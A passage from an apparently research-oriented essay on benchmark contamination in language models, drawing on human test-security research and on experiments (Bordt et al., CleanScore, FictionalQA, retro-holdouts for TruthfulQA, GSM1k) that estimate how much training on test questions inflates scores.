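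Phelps's explanation also fits other cases. Andrews (2016) reports in *Test-score inflation can boost graduation rates but comes with consequences* that graders of New York's high school exit exams raised the scores of 40% of the students who had fallen just short. Poor controls let them do this, but they did it near a mark that had consequences. Cannell's data cannot separate motive from opportunity in this way. With public AI benchmarks there is little need to choose between motive and opportunity, since companies advertise the scores and the questions have no security.

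### Candidates who take the same test twice

School studies mostly compare different year groups. Research on people who repeat a test is more relevant to how much exposure to a particular item raises scores. In 2007, John Hausknecht and colleagues combined 50 studies of cognitive ability tests, covering 134,436 people. Scores rose by an average of 0.26 standard deviations at the second attempt, enough to move a candidate from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. The rise was larger when people had coaching between attempts, and when they took the identical form again.

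In a 1984 review of 40 studies, James Kulik and colleagues found that test-takers gained 0.42 standard deviations when they retook the identical form and 0.23 when they took a parallel one. If the studies were otherwise alike, a little over half of the gain on identical forms came from general familiarity with the test and the rest from having seen the particular questions.

Certification exams give a different result. Mark Raymond, Sandra Neustel and Dan Anderson studied repeat candidates in 2007 and found little or no advantage from getting the same form again. In a follow-up experiment in 2009, they randomly assigned 541 people who had failed a national certification exam to take either the same form or a parallel one at their second attempt. Those with the same form answered faster, which suggests that they recognised some of the questions, but the two groups improved by the same amount.

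A likely reason is that ability tests often contain puzzles, where someone who has worked out the trick once can use it again, while certification exams mostly test professional knowledge. A radiographer who didn't know a fact at the first attempt won't know it at the second just because the question looks familiar, and examiners don't hand out the answers. Factuality questions are more like certification questions. Seeing "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" without the answer is of little use to a person or a language model. But the files OpenAI published for SimpleQA also contain the answers.

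### Leaked questions and stolen answer keys

In 1994 the coaching company Kaplan sent employees to take the new computerised version of the GRE, an admission test for graduate schools. They memorised enough questions to show how easily the question pool could leak. The test's owner, Educational Testing Service (ETS), reduced the number of test days. In 2002 ETS found websites in China and South Korea where candidates had posted questions and answers from memory. It withdrew the computerised test from several Asian markets and returned to paper tests.

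Gregory Cizek and James Wollack's 2017 handbook on detecting cheating includes data from a licensing exam where questions leaked on a smaller scale. One form had 170 scored questions and 1,636 candidates. The organisation running the exam judged that 64 of the questions (38%) had leaked, but it flagged only 46 candidates (under 3%) as probable cheats, so few seem to have used the leaked questions.

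The leak could still raise an individual's score substantially. A candidate who would otherwise answer 60% of the questions correctly, but had memorised the answers to all 64 leaked questions, would score about 75%. The average would hardly change if only 3% of candidates did this. A leak may reach a much larger share of language models, because many developers collect text from the same websites.

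Investigators usually look for candidates who do much better on leaked questions than on secure ones, or who answer the leaked ones suspiciously fast. Some exam programmes also include a few easy, unscored questions and deliberately record wrong answers to them in the key. Someone who has memorised a stolen key will give those wrong answers, which is strong evidence against that candidate because an honest one would get such easy questions right.

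### Limiting how often a question appears

Computerised adaptive tests created a particular need to protect questions. After each reply, the program estimates the candidate's ability and selects the question that should make the estimate most precise. Without any restriction it gives the same few excellent questions to nearly everyone, and these soon leak. In 1985 Sympson and Hetter, who worked on the US armed forces' entrance test, proposed what became the standard remedy. Each question gets a number K between 0 and 1, which is the probability that the program will actually use the question after selecting it. The test makers find the values of K by simulation:

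1. Choose a maximum exposure rate r, such as 0.2, and set K to 1 for every question.
2. Simulate the test for several thousand imaginary candidates with a realistic spread of ability. Each time the program selects a question, draw a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is no higher than K, the candidate gets the question. Otherwise, set that question aside for this candidate and try the next best one.
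3. For each question, calculate S, the share of candidates for whom the program selected it.
4. Set K to r / S if S is greater than r, and to 1 if it isn't.
5. Make sure that at least as many questions have a K of 1 as the test is long, raising the highest values if necessary, so that the program can't run out of questions.
6. Repeat from step 2 with the new values until the highest exposure rate settles close to r.

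If the program selects a question for 80% of candidates and r is 0.2, K becomes 0.25, and about 20% of candidates see the question. The exposure rates of all questions add up to the length of the test, so a 30-question test with a maximum rate of 0.2 needs a pool of at least 150 questions. The program also has to use some less informative questions, which makes the scores slightly less precise.

The method limits the share of candidates who see a question, but the number of people who have seen it keeps growing. With 50,000 candidates a year, up to 10,000 could see the same question, so test makers also rotate their pools and retire old questions.

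### How language models differ from pupils and candidates

The findings about predictable topics apply fairly directly to language models, because developers can reallocate training text much as teachers reallocate lessons. But the percentages from Kentucky and New York don't transfer, because they reflect how schools responded to particular tests over several years and how those tests differed from NAEP.

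A more basic difference is that a language model can store long passages word for word, while an exam candidate may remember only a few dozen questions. A model trained on SimpleQA's public answer key is therefore more like a candidate with a stolen key than one retaking the exam. But it won't necessarily retain the whole key, since it may learn little from a single copy among trillions of words.

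People also improve with practice because they become calmer, manage their time better or know what to expect. A model whose parameters stay fixed does not improve by answering a test. Repeated testing can raise scores only through the developer, who can keep the questions or choose between versions of the model by their scores. Models also don't get nervous or lose interest in a test that doesn't count, so one of the main doubts about comparing students' results on state tests and NAEP doesn't apply to them. An auditor still has to check whether the model declined more questions on one test than on the other.

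Exposure control works for people because most of them take a test only once or twice. Suppose a benchmark maker had a secret pool of 10,000 questions and used a random 1,000 for each run. A developer who tested 20 versions of a model and kept the questions each time would have collected about 88% of the pool. A limit on exposure would therefore have to apply to everything a developer sees, not to each model separately.

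Evaluators who still have a copy of a language model from before a benchmark's release can test it today on both the published questions and a set of new ones. Koretz and his colleagues in New York had no comparable way to find out how pupils would have done on the audit items before teachers knew the test.

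## Experiments that train models on test questions

Researchers who build their own language models can train the same model twice, include the test questions in only one of the runs, and attribute the difference in scores to exposure.

*When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) describes a careful version of this design, using the reading test SQuAD. The contaminated run includes 200 of its items and holds out another 200. A clean run includes neither set but is otherwise identical, down to the order of the remaining text. The effect of exposure is the gap between exposed and held-out items in the contaminated model, minus the same gap in the clean model. This removes any difference in difficulty between the two sets. Comparing the held-out items across the two runs also shows whether exposure to some questions helped with others.

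Most of the experiments below use mathematics, reading or multiple-choice tests, so their figures apply to closed-book factuality benchmarks only by analogy.

### How much each copy adds

Magar and Schwartz (2022), in *Data Contamination*, ran one of the first controlled experiments. They trained BERT, an early language model, on Wikipedia text mixed with labelled sentences from a test in which the model grades how positive film-review sentences are. They then fine-tuned it, or trained it further on examples of the task. When the training text contained 200 copies of each test sentence, the model's accuracy was almost 40 points higher on those sentences than on unseen ones. But memorising the labels didn't always help. In a run with 100 copies and ten times as much Wikipedia text, the model could fill in the labels of seen sentences 15 points more accurately than those of unseen ones, but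 it gained less than one point on the test itself.

In *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024) repeated the pretraining, the long initial stage on bulk text, of a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that writes text. Adding one copy of SQuAD's texts without the answers to the training data raised the score from 9.1 to 9.8 out of 100, and adding a copy with the answers raised it to 11.5. The small gain without answers fits the results for repeat candidates in certification exams. Scores rose until about ten copies and then fell, in some cases below the uncontaminated level by 20 copies. Later, larger experiments have not found this decline.

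The most detailed figures come from Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*. They mixed questions from seven multiple-choice and yes/no benchmarks, kept 10,000 out of the training text, and inserted the rest with varying numbers of copies. They also removed near-duplicates, because they found that every common benchmark contained some questions that gave away the answers to others. The table shows accuracy for models trained on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, following the Chinchilla rule.

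| Parameters | Held-out questions | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 96.5% |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 95.5% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 95.4% |

In the largest model, the first four copies of the test questions added almost 4 points each, the next eight just under 2 each, and the remaining 132 about 0.1 each. In preliminary tests, a single copy often changed the score by only one or two points, which was within the margin of error. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies. When every model trained on 7 billion tokens, four copies added 5 points for the smallest and 20 for the largest.

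These models didn't have to write an answer, because the researchers took the option with the highest probability. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested models that had to write out full solutions to the 5,000 competition problems in MATH. They varied the number of copies of the test set in the training data from 0 to 3,162, and trained a separate model for each number at each of five sizes, from 34 to 344 million parameters. Up to ten copies made hardly any difference, but at around 100 the scores jumped to the maximum.

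A SimpleQA answer such as "Michio Sugeno" is only a few tokens long. A model probably needs fewer copies to memorise it than to memorise a long mathematical solution, but more than it needs to change its choice among four options. Random sampling also disrupts short answers less. Schaeffer and colleagues tested their largest model after 316 copies by raising the temperature, a setting that makes word choice more random, from 0 to 1. Accuracy fell by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by nearly 100% on solutions of 400.

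Fewer copies are enough in fine-tuning, where the test questions make up a much larger share of the text. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports an experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. Fine-tuning it on three copies of six mathematics and science benchmarks raised its average score from 42.5% to 53.3%. The gain was 18 points on one competition and zero on another. Fine-tuning on 1.2 million clean examples instead gave a higher average, 61.2%.

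### What later training erases

Bordt and colleagues also kept training their smallest model on fresh text, and the advantage shrank. Twelve copies spread through the training text added 18 points at twice the Chinchilla length, but nothing measurable at 15 times. In another run, they inserted all the copies between one and two Chinchilla lengths. Every number of copies they tested still had an effect at three lengths, but even 144 copies had none at seven. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment and found forgetting too, though the effect of 144 copies was still statistically significant after five further lengths. The smallest number of copies also had a significant effect while the intermediate numbers didn't, which may well be chance.

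Forgetting also occurs in larger models. Bordt and colleagues took a partly trained copy of OLMo-7B, an openly documented model with 7 billion parameters, and added four copies of four benchmarks to its training data. Accuracy rose by 17 points on average. They then continued normal training for 13% of its remaining length, and 87% of the gain disappeared. The remaining effect was about 2 points on two of the benchmarks and not significant on the other two.

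One cause of forgetting is weight decay, a routine setting that shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step. If γᵢ is the step size at step i and λ the strength of the decay, then by step T the direct contribution of an update made at step s has shrunk to

(1 − γₛ₊₁λ)(1 − γₛ₊₂λ) … (1 − γ_Tλ)

of its original size. The models in the experiments forgot faster than this formula implies, so Bordt and colleagues used it as a cautious estimate for models too large to experiment on. They concluded that Meta's Llama 3 405B had probably forgotten the first 10% of its training data.

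These results are reason to doubt that a stray copy of a benchmark among trillions of tokens has much effect. They are less reassuring about a benchmark that is popular on the web, because the experiments fixed the number of copies and then added clean text, whereas a developer who collects more web text also collects more copies. Copies spread evenly through training had a stronger effect than copies bunched at the start or the end. When the researchers repeated the same 100 million tokens instead of supplying fresh text, the model stopped forgetting before the effect reached zero. They also warn that models may forget unique strings differently from ordinary benchmark questions. An obscure name or date is more like a unique string than a question about everyday physics is.

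The effect of timing depends on the training method. Magar and Schwartz found that early contamination added up to 17 points and late contamination added none, the opposite of what Bordt and colleagues found. Magar and Schwartz reduced the step size towards the end of training, and when they kept it constant, late contamination had more effect.

Ordinary fine-tuning can reduce a contaminated score. Schaeffer and colleagues fine-tuned their models on MATH's separate practice problems. This improved predictions of the test solutions for models that had seen fewer than ten copies of the test. Models that had seen more than ten copies predicted the solutions worse afterwards, because they forgot some of what they had memorised.

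### Questions in other words

Google searched the training text of its language model PaLM for leaked test questions and counted a question as contaminated if at least 70% of its eight-word sequences appeared there. This rule would miss the rephrased SimpleQA question "Which scientist won the Frank Rosenblatt Award of the IEEE for 2010?", which shares no run of more than three words with the original. *BAITBENCH* (2026) cites a 2023 study of such rephrased test items, by Shuo Yang and four colleagues, as evidence that paraphrasing can bypass filters based on matching text.

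A paraphrased test question that gets past the filter can help a model almost as much as the original. *CleanScore* (2026) deliberately contaminated four models and tested them on the leaked questions in both the original wording and new wordings. Scores rose by 25.2 points on the original wording and 19.2 on the new ones, so about three quarters of the gain survived rewording. An auditor who counted only the difference between the two as inflation would have found 6 of the 25 points. For one model, the difference had the wrong sign, although the model had learned nearly a fifth of the leaked items.

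Schaeffer and colleagues found the reverse. When they reworded the MATH problems but kept the numbers, contaminated models of every size dropped to the same near-zero scores as clean ones. Their models were tiny and couldn't do the mathematics, so they could only reproduce a long memorised string when given the exact wording of the problem. A larger model that has learned that Sugeno won the award has a much shorter answer to retrieve, so *CleanScore* is probably the better guide to factual questions.

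Training on leaked questions can also raise scores on questions that never leaked. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) describes experiments with MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning about stories. The researchers fine-tuned three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on 10,000 examples, and in the contaminated runs 500 of these were reworded test items. The table shows how far the contaminated models outscored the clean ones.

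| Model | Items whose paraphrases were in training | Other items from the same test |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B, 10 passes | 16.9 points | 11.4 points |
| Qwen3-8B, 10 passes | 13.2 points | 9.9 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 5 passes | 15.0 points | 12.6 points |

At least two thirds of each gain extended to questions the models hadn't been trained on in any wording. Only the remaining 2 to 6 points would count as E in the earlier sum, the additional gain on exposed items. The gain that extended to unseen questions is either a real improvement in reasoning or, as the paper's title implies, familiarity with one type of puzzle.

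Training on one reasoning puzzle may help a model solve another, because the same method may work for both. It is less obvious why learning one fact should help with an unrelated one.

### FictionalQA and invented facts

A researcher who wants to know whether a model learned a fact from a particular text has to be sure that it didn't know the fact already. Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025), in *FICTIONALQA*, solved this by making the facts up. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o produce the material in stages:

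1. It wrote 100 short premises for realistic but fictional events.
2. It expanded each premise into a fact sheet of people, places and other details.
3. From each fact sheet it wrote documents in five styles: news article, social media feed, encyclopedia entry, corporate document and blog post.
4. For each document it wrote questions with short answers, such as "Where was the first pilot test of the Ring of Silence Protocol conducted?" (Lake Ypsilon).
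5. It then tried to answer the questions without the documents, and the researchers used only those it couldn't answer.

The researchers trained models from Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma families, the largest with at least 8 billion parameters, on a mixture of about 5% fictional documents and 95% ordinary web text. The questions never entered the training data, so any gain in answering them had to come from the documents, not from memorising the questions. To see what kind of documents helped, the researchers held out a different set in different runs: some documents about every event, all documents in one style, or all documents about a third of the events.

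Training on the documents improved the answers, but training on web text alone didn't. Larger models gained more. Models that had never seen a news article about an event did about as well as those that had seen all five styles, so what they learned was not tied to one style of writing.

Models trained on the fact sheets improved least on the questions, although the sheets list the facts most plainly and the models soon memorised them almost word for word. When the team raised the share of fiction in the mixture to 50% or 100%, the models again seemed only to memorise the text. Similarly, in the experiment by Lin, Berges and colleagues on the Wikipedia articles behind SimpleQA, repeated copies helped much less than varied study material. A model trained on many identical copies of an answer key may therefore learn less about the facts in it than one trained on the same facts in several forms.

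In the comparison between events, Llama 3.1 8B was trained on documents covering two thirds of the events, then tested on all of them with four-option multiple-choice questions.

| Questions about | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events in the training documents | 31.9% | 45.3% | 13.4 points |
| Events held out completely | 30.5% | 43.4% | 12.9 points |

The model improved almost as much on events it had never read about. The half-point difference has a standard error of at least 1.7 points, so the facts themselves may have contributed a few points or nothing.

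Some of the questions suggest that the model learned to rule out wrong options without knowing the answer. One about a held-out event asks who discovered the "Waterfall Whisper phenomenon" and offers the options "tie", "Western and Eastern", "acoustic engineering and psychological principles" and "Thomas Bright". The model chose "tie" before training and "Thomas Bright" afterwards, presumably because it had learned how this sort of question works and only one option is a person. The team's method of assembling wrong answers had also accidentally put "Western and Eastern" among the options for about a third of the questions, and the model learned to avoid it. Avoiding that option can't be the whole explanation, because when Kirchenbauer and colleagues set aside the questions where the model had merely dropped it, the model had still learned 21% of the questions it could have learned about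 trained events and 19% of those about held-out ones. Shared names and words between the two sets of documents didn't explain the similarity either.

FictionalQA therefore shows clearly that training on documents can improve a model's answers to questions it has never seen, but it gives much weaker evidence that the model learned the individual facts. Scores on a multiple-choice test of facts can rise by 13 points for reasons other than knowledge of those facts. The multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA is more susceptible to this problem than SimpleQA and FACTS Parametric, which offer no options to eliminate. Kirchenbauer and colleagues also leave open whether their results would hold if the fictional documents made up a far smaller share of trillions of training tokens.

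### Practice with the task

An earlier experiment suggested that training on similar material could explain much of what looks like contamination. In *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024) continued pretraining GPT-2 Large on test items from summarising and question-answering benchmarks. They trained some models on exact copies and others on items with machine-written answers, a changed format or missing parts. For each version, they trained a comparison model on the same kind of material from items outside the test. The comparison models often did just as well. Only fine-tuning directly on the test items gave a consistently larger gain.

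Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call the general practice "training on the test task". It includes adding question-and-answer exercises to the pretraining text and choosing the mixture of text by its effect on benchmark scores. They don't consider it cheating, and think it is probably unavoidable. But one model can look more capable than another only because it has had more of this training.

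They tested 56 models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. To separate progress from sheer size, they fitted the equation

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + ε

where A is a model's accuracy, C the amount of computation in its pretraining, c the point at which scores begin to rise above chance, r the accuracy of random guessing, and ε noise. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal computation. The lead was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

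The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data, either about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks or 600,000 mathematics problems. The lead dropped to half a point on both tests and was no longer statistically significant. Before this fine-tuning, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models looked better than Meta's Llama 2 models, and the older Pythia models did no better than chance. Afterwards, all three families scored about equally well for the same amount of computation.

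Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues have good evidence that newer models led on MMLU mainly because they were better at multiple choice, not because they had memorised answers that fine-tuning then made them forget, as it did in Schaeffer and colleagues' experiment. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no significant lead when the researchers compared the probabilities of the possible answers without listing them as options, but they led by 11 to 12 points when the same questions had lettered options. Removing the options from MMLU questions reduced the lead from about 7 points to less than 1. Memorised answers should have given newer models a lead in both formats.

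Newer models may still know more than older ones, since they were often trained with more computation, and the equation removes its effect. The study covers models from several years ago and doesn't include a benchmark like SimpleQA, which has less format to practise. Its most useful lesson for factuality scores is that two models may be differently prepared for a benchmark even if neither has seen any of its questions.

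*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) extended the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. Different benchmarks often rank the same models differently, even when they are meant to test similar skills, but equal practice made the rankings more alike. The average Kendall's τ between benchmarks rose from 0.52 before practice to 0.76 after it, according to a Paper Notes summary of the study. Ignoring ties, this means that two benchmarks put a pair of models in the same order 76% of the time before practice and 88% after.

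Equal practice requires suitable practice material, which many benchmarks lack. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) instead uses one example from the benchmark, followed by reinforcement learning (training by reward) on the remaining questions. This method brought the rankings on two mathematics tests closer together in much the same way.

The procedure also has theoretical support. *Leaderboard Incentives* treats benchmarks as a game between developers and proves that current benchmarks have no Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no developer could do better by changing only its own strategy. Under mild conditions, fine-tuning every model before the test produces exactly one equilibrium, which ranks the models by their underlying quality. But this procedure measures what a model could do after the same preparation as the others, while most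 users want to know how often the released model is right.

### From planted questions to released models

Experiments that plant test questions in training data show that exposure can raise scores by tens of points, but not how much it raised the score of any model on the market. If s is the share of a benchmark's items that leaked and g is the average gain per leaked item, the inflation is s × g. SimpleQA's answer key is public, so s could be close to 1. If so, a g of 25 points, the gain in *CleanScore*, would more than explain the 17.6-point rise from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro on SimpleQA Verified. A g of about 2 points, the gain that remained in OLMo-7B after further training, would explain almost none of it. Neither figure comes from a factuality benchmark or from a model close to Gemini's size.

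Narrowing the range would require knowing how many copies of the test questions a model saw, in what wording and at what stage of training. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position: Language model developers should report train-test overlap* that most models have no public figures on this, and that outsiders can't produce any because they lack access to the training data.

A developer could measure the effect in its own model by deliberately leaking some questions into the training data. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, using the Hubble models, which are pairs of 8-billion-parameter models trained on 500 billion tokens. One model in each pair was trained on between 1 and 256 copies of various test items, including short factual questions from the PopQA benchmark, and the other was trained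 on none.

The method needs estimates of the probability m that each item leaked and the probability q that the model would have answered it correctly without the leak. Developers can learn to estimate m from the items they leaked themselves, because a model usually assigns unusually high probability to text it has memorised. The corrected score for the item is mq + (1 − m)y, where y is 1 if the model answered correctly and 0 if it didn't. For example, if a model correctly answers a question with m = 0.8 and q = 0.3, it scores 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.44 on that question.

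Ten deliberately leaked examples were enough to calibrate m, though estimating q took far more data. The method is weakest when the model has seen a leaked question only a few times. Given one leaked and one clean PopQA question, a simple measure of predictability identified the leaked one 99.7% of the time after 64 or more copies, 72% after 16, and 55% after a single copy, which is barely above chance. The correction also does not remove gains that spread to questions that didn't leak, which made up most of the gain in the MuSR experiments, because Wei, Li and colleagues count them as genuine generalisation.

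## Newly written questions compared with published ones

People outside an AI company can't see its training data or plant questions in it, but they can write new questions like a benchmark's and test the company's models on both sets. The ideal comparison set would be a holdout, a random part of the original questions that the benchmark's makers had kept private. TruthfulQA has none, so more than two years after its release, Haimes, Wenner and colleagues wrote a substitute holdout for part of the benchmark, which they call a retro-holdout. Their study, *Benchmark Inflation* (2024), is the most direct measurement of score inflation on a factuality benchmark.

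### Rebuilding part of TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA contains both filtered and unfiltered questions. The filtered ones are what remained of a large initial set after removing those that a version of GPT-3 answered correctly. The unfiltered ones were written afterward, inspired by the filtered ones, and were not put through the same test. The filtering can't be repeated because that version of GPT-3 is no longer available, so Haimes and colleagues wrote new counterparts only for the unfiltered questions. They completed these for one category, Misconceptions.

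For each new question, the question writers drew an original at random and wrote another on a similar topic, with similar sentence structure. They tried to match the number of answer options and other features of the original benchmark, such as its frequent references to the United States and its many questions beginning "What happens if". Their guide rules out discoveries and cultural references from after the benchmark's release, and recommends including mistakes like those in the original. They used no language models to write the questions, so that a model's style couldn't affect the results.

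The new set then had to pass four tests for differences from the original, each at the usual 5% significance level.

- **Difficulty:** three models from before TruthfulQA's release answered both sets. Their scores differed by 1.3 points (GPT-NeoX 20B), 1.2 points (Babbage-002) and 3.3 points (Davinci-002), with errors of 2.8, 7.4 and 8.0 points.
- **Meaning:** software converted each question and its options into numbers that represent their meaning. The team compared the average similarity within each set with what random reshuffling of the two sets would produce. The p-value was 6.7%, so the new set passed narrowly.
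- **Classification:** the team trained BERT to recognise which set a question came from. It was right 53.7% of the time on questions kept out of its training, compared with 50% for guessing.
- **Human judgement:** 23 people studied ten labelled examples from each set, then tried to find the new question in groups of three. They succeeded in 31.3% of 230 attempts, slightly less often than by guessing.

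### Results for 20 models

Haimes and colleagues tested 20 models on both sets in multiple-choice form. They changed the order of the options and repeated each question at least five times, normally until one answer had a clear lead. Some models scored up to 16 points higher on the published questions. The gap was 13.1 points for GPT-3.5, 11.1 for GPT-4 and 8.5 for Mistral 7B, a small downloadable model. Anthropic's Claude models also had inflated scores.

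The gap leaves out some benefits of practice. In TruthfulQA, for example, the option "I have no comment" is almost always correct when it appears. A model that has learned to pick it will gain on both the published and the new questions, because the new ones imitate the old. Of the terms in the earlier sum, the gap includes the additional gain on exposed items and any luck from choosing between versions of a model by their TruthfulQA scores, but not familiarity with the format.

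By these figures, comparing GPT-4 with a model from before TruthfulQA would overestimate its progress by about 11 points. GPT-3.5's score was inflated more than GPT-4's, so comparing those two would underestimate the progress by 2 points. That difference is well within the error, and the comparison therefore gives no sign that exposure inflated the gain from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

### How much the likeness tests prove

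The new set is small. A classifier that is right 53.7% of the time would have the reported p-value of 47% only if each set had roughly 50 to 60 questions. With so few questions, the standard error of one model's gap is about 7 to 9 points. Mistral 7B's gap could easily be luck, and even GPT-4's would be weak evidence by itself. The other models add less support than independent results would, because they all answered the same questions. If the new questions happened to be a few points harder, every model would do worse on them.

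The difficulty test should rule out a difference in difficulty between the two sets of questions, but it depends on three old models with little knowledge. Haimes and colleagues compare this to giving a primary school pupil two mathematics tests, one covering all the school years and the other replacing the last few with university material. The pupil will probably get similar marks on both, although the second test is much harder. The team tried to improve the old models' performance by allowing several answers per question, showing examples and using a more helpful prompt, but the margins of error for Babbage-002 and Davinci-002 are still large enough to hide a difference of 10 points.

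Failing to find a difference doesn't prove that two sets are the same, and a difference is easier to miss when the sets are small. A stricter test would set the largest tolerable difference in difficulty in advance, then show that the true difference is smaller. For a model that answers half the questions correctly, showing that the difference is under 5 percentage points would take more than 500 questions in each set. Comparing human accuracy on the two sets would also help, but none of the four tests does this.

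Still, unequal difficulty is unlikely to explain the whole gap between scores on the new and original questions. The new questions would have to be much harder for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, hardly any harder for GPT-NeoX, and indistinguishable from the originals to people and to BERT. TruthfulQA scores were therefore probably inflated in 2024, but the inflation for a typical model could be anything from a few points to more than 15.

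The result also can't be extended to current models, because parts of the new set were on the web from January 2024 and it is suitable only for models whose training data ends before then. Nobody seems to have repeated the test with a newer set. There is also no strong link yet between these gaps and memorisation. When another team hid a wrong option from TruthfulQA questions and asked models to fill it in, Mistral 7B reproduced the exact wording more often than GPT-4 or ChatGPT, although its gap was the smallest of the three.

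### GSM1k

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, describe a much larger rebuilt test, GSM1k, which is a new version of the GSM8K set of school mathematics problems. The team, at the data company Scale AI, gave writers three GSM8K problems as examples and asked for new ones with a particular number of steps. The writers produced 2,108 problems, of which 1,375 passed both a check against an independent solution and an audit. The team then removed 170 so that the answers would be similar in size to those in GSM8K, because language models make more mistakes with large numbers.

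Unlike the TruthfulQA study, the GSM1k study measured how hard the problems were for people. Fourteen people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems in 15 minutes and 4.36 GSM1k problems in the same amount of time, so the new problems were no harder and perhaps slightly easier. When shown five problems, one of them new, people picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

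Language models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems in GSM1k than on the published ones. In an early version of the paper, the largest drop was 13 points. Nearly every model in Microsoft's Phi family and in the Mistral family did worse on GSM1k. Leading models such as GPT-4, Gemini and Claude scored about the same on both tests. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems.

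Each test has more than 1,200 problems, so the standard error of these drops is about 2 points, and chance doesn't explain the largest ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the strongest models had learned to solve such problems in general, so having seen some of them before didn't help. They cite Mistral Large, the only Mistral model without a drop, because they think it unlikely that Mistral had protected only its largest model from leaked questions.

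This explanation doesn't apply well to factual questions, because a capable model can work out the answer to a new arithmetic problem but not who won an engineering award it has never read about. Leaked answers could therefore still help the best models on a factuality benchmark when they no longer help on GSM8K. GPT-4 had a gap on TruthfulQA and hardly any on GSM8K, which fits this reasoning, but the two studies differ in too many ways for a firm conclusion.

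#### Memorisation or something else

Zhang and colleagues also measured how much probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8K test, as a sign of memorisation. Models that assigned it a higher probability tended to have larger drops, with a rank correlation of 0.36. This figure is given as r² in the paper's summary but as a correlation in the main text. If the main text is right, this measure of memorisation accounts for about 13% of the variation in how the models rank by size of drop.

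Results for individual models also suggest other causes. Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL had one of the largest score drops, although it assigned a fairly low probability to the test. Its developers had trained it with machine-written solution steps, which may have conveyed information about the test's reasoning without including its problems. The Llemma models' scores hardly dropped, although the models assigned the test a high probability and their developers had found a few GSM8K problems in the training text. Zhang and colleagues therefore suspect that developers also inflated scores by collecting similar problems or by choosing between model versions based on their results.

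Haimes and colleagues applied their own similarity tests to the 50 GSM1k problems then available. The problems failed the comparison of meaning, with a p-value of 3.0%, and BERT distinguished them from GSM8K problems slightly but significantly better than chance. These results suggest that the two benchmarks aren't identical. But a classifier may detect differences in wording that don't affect difficulty, and the 50 problems were only a small part of GSM1k. Human solving rates are better evidence on difficulty, and they suggest that the drops are, if anything, slightly understated.

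Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, argues that the drops could still come from memorised problems, from a difference that the matching missed, or from adaptation to GSM8K's conventions. He proposes training a classifier to tell the two tests apart from their full text, without using any of the language models under examination. If it can't, the matching worked. If it can, researchers can look at which features distinguish the new problems. He would prefer benchmark makers to set aside a random part of every new benchmark from the start, because random selection makes matching unnecessary.

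A related test shows how easily new questions can differ from published ones without anyone noticing. For *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues made 50 versions of each of 100 GSM8K problems by changing the names and numbers. Scores fell for nearly all of the 25 models, and they took this as a sign that the models couldn't really reason. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of the models with a statistical method that gives each original problem its own difficulty level, and found that scores changed significantly for only 8 of them.

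Długosz and colleagues also found that the new versions contained larger numbers than the originals. After they adjusted for this, 4 of the 8 significant results were no longer significant. Mirzadeh and colleagues had treated the score on the original 100 problems as exact when they compared the new scores with it. They accept in *GSM-Symbolic* that their results wouldn't be significant under their critics' assumptions, but they don't think extensive statistical testing adds much to their main point.

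GSM1k does not seem to have been reanalyzed in the same way, but these objections apply less to it because it has many more independent problems and its makers matched the size of the answers. In a rebuilt factuality benchmark, a difference in how obscure the facts are could cause the same problem as the large numbers did. A writer could match SimpleQA's style exactly and still choose facts that appear on twice as many web pages.

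### Older rebuilt tests for images and reading

In 2019, before language models became popular, Benjamin Recht and colleagues made new versions of two image recognition benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, by closely following the original procedures. Models' accuracy was 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet. But the models ranked in nearly the same order, and gains on the old images came with somewhat larger gains on the new ones.

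Scores fell on the new images, but newer models kept their gains over older ones. If a decade of tuning against the public images had produced gains only on those images, the newest and highest-scoring models should have lost the most. They didn't, so Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder.

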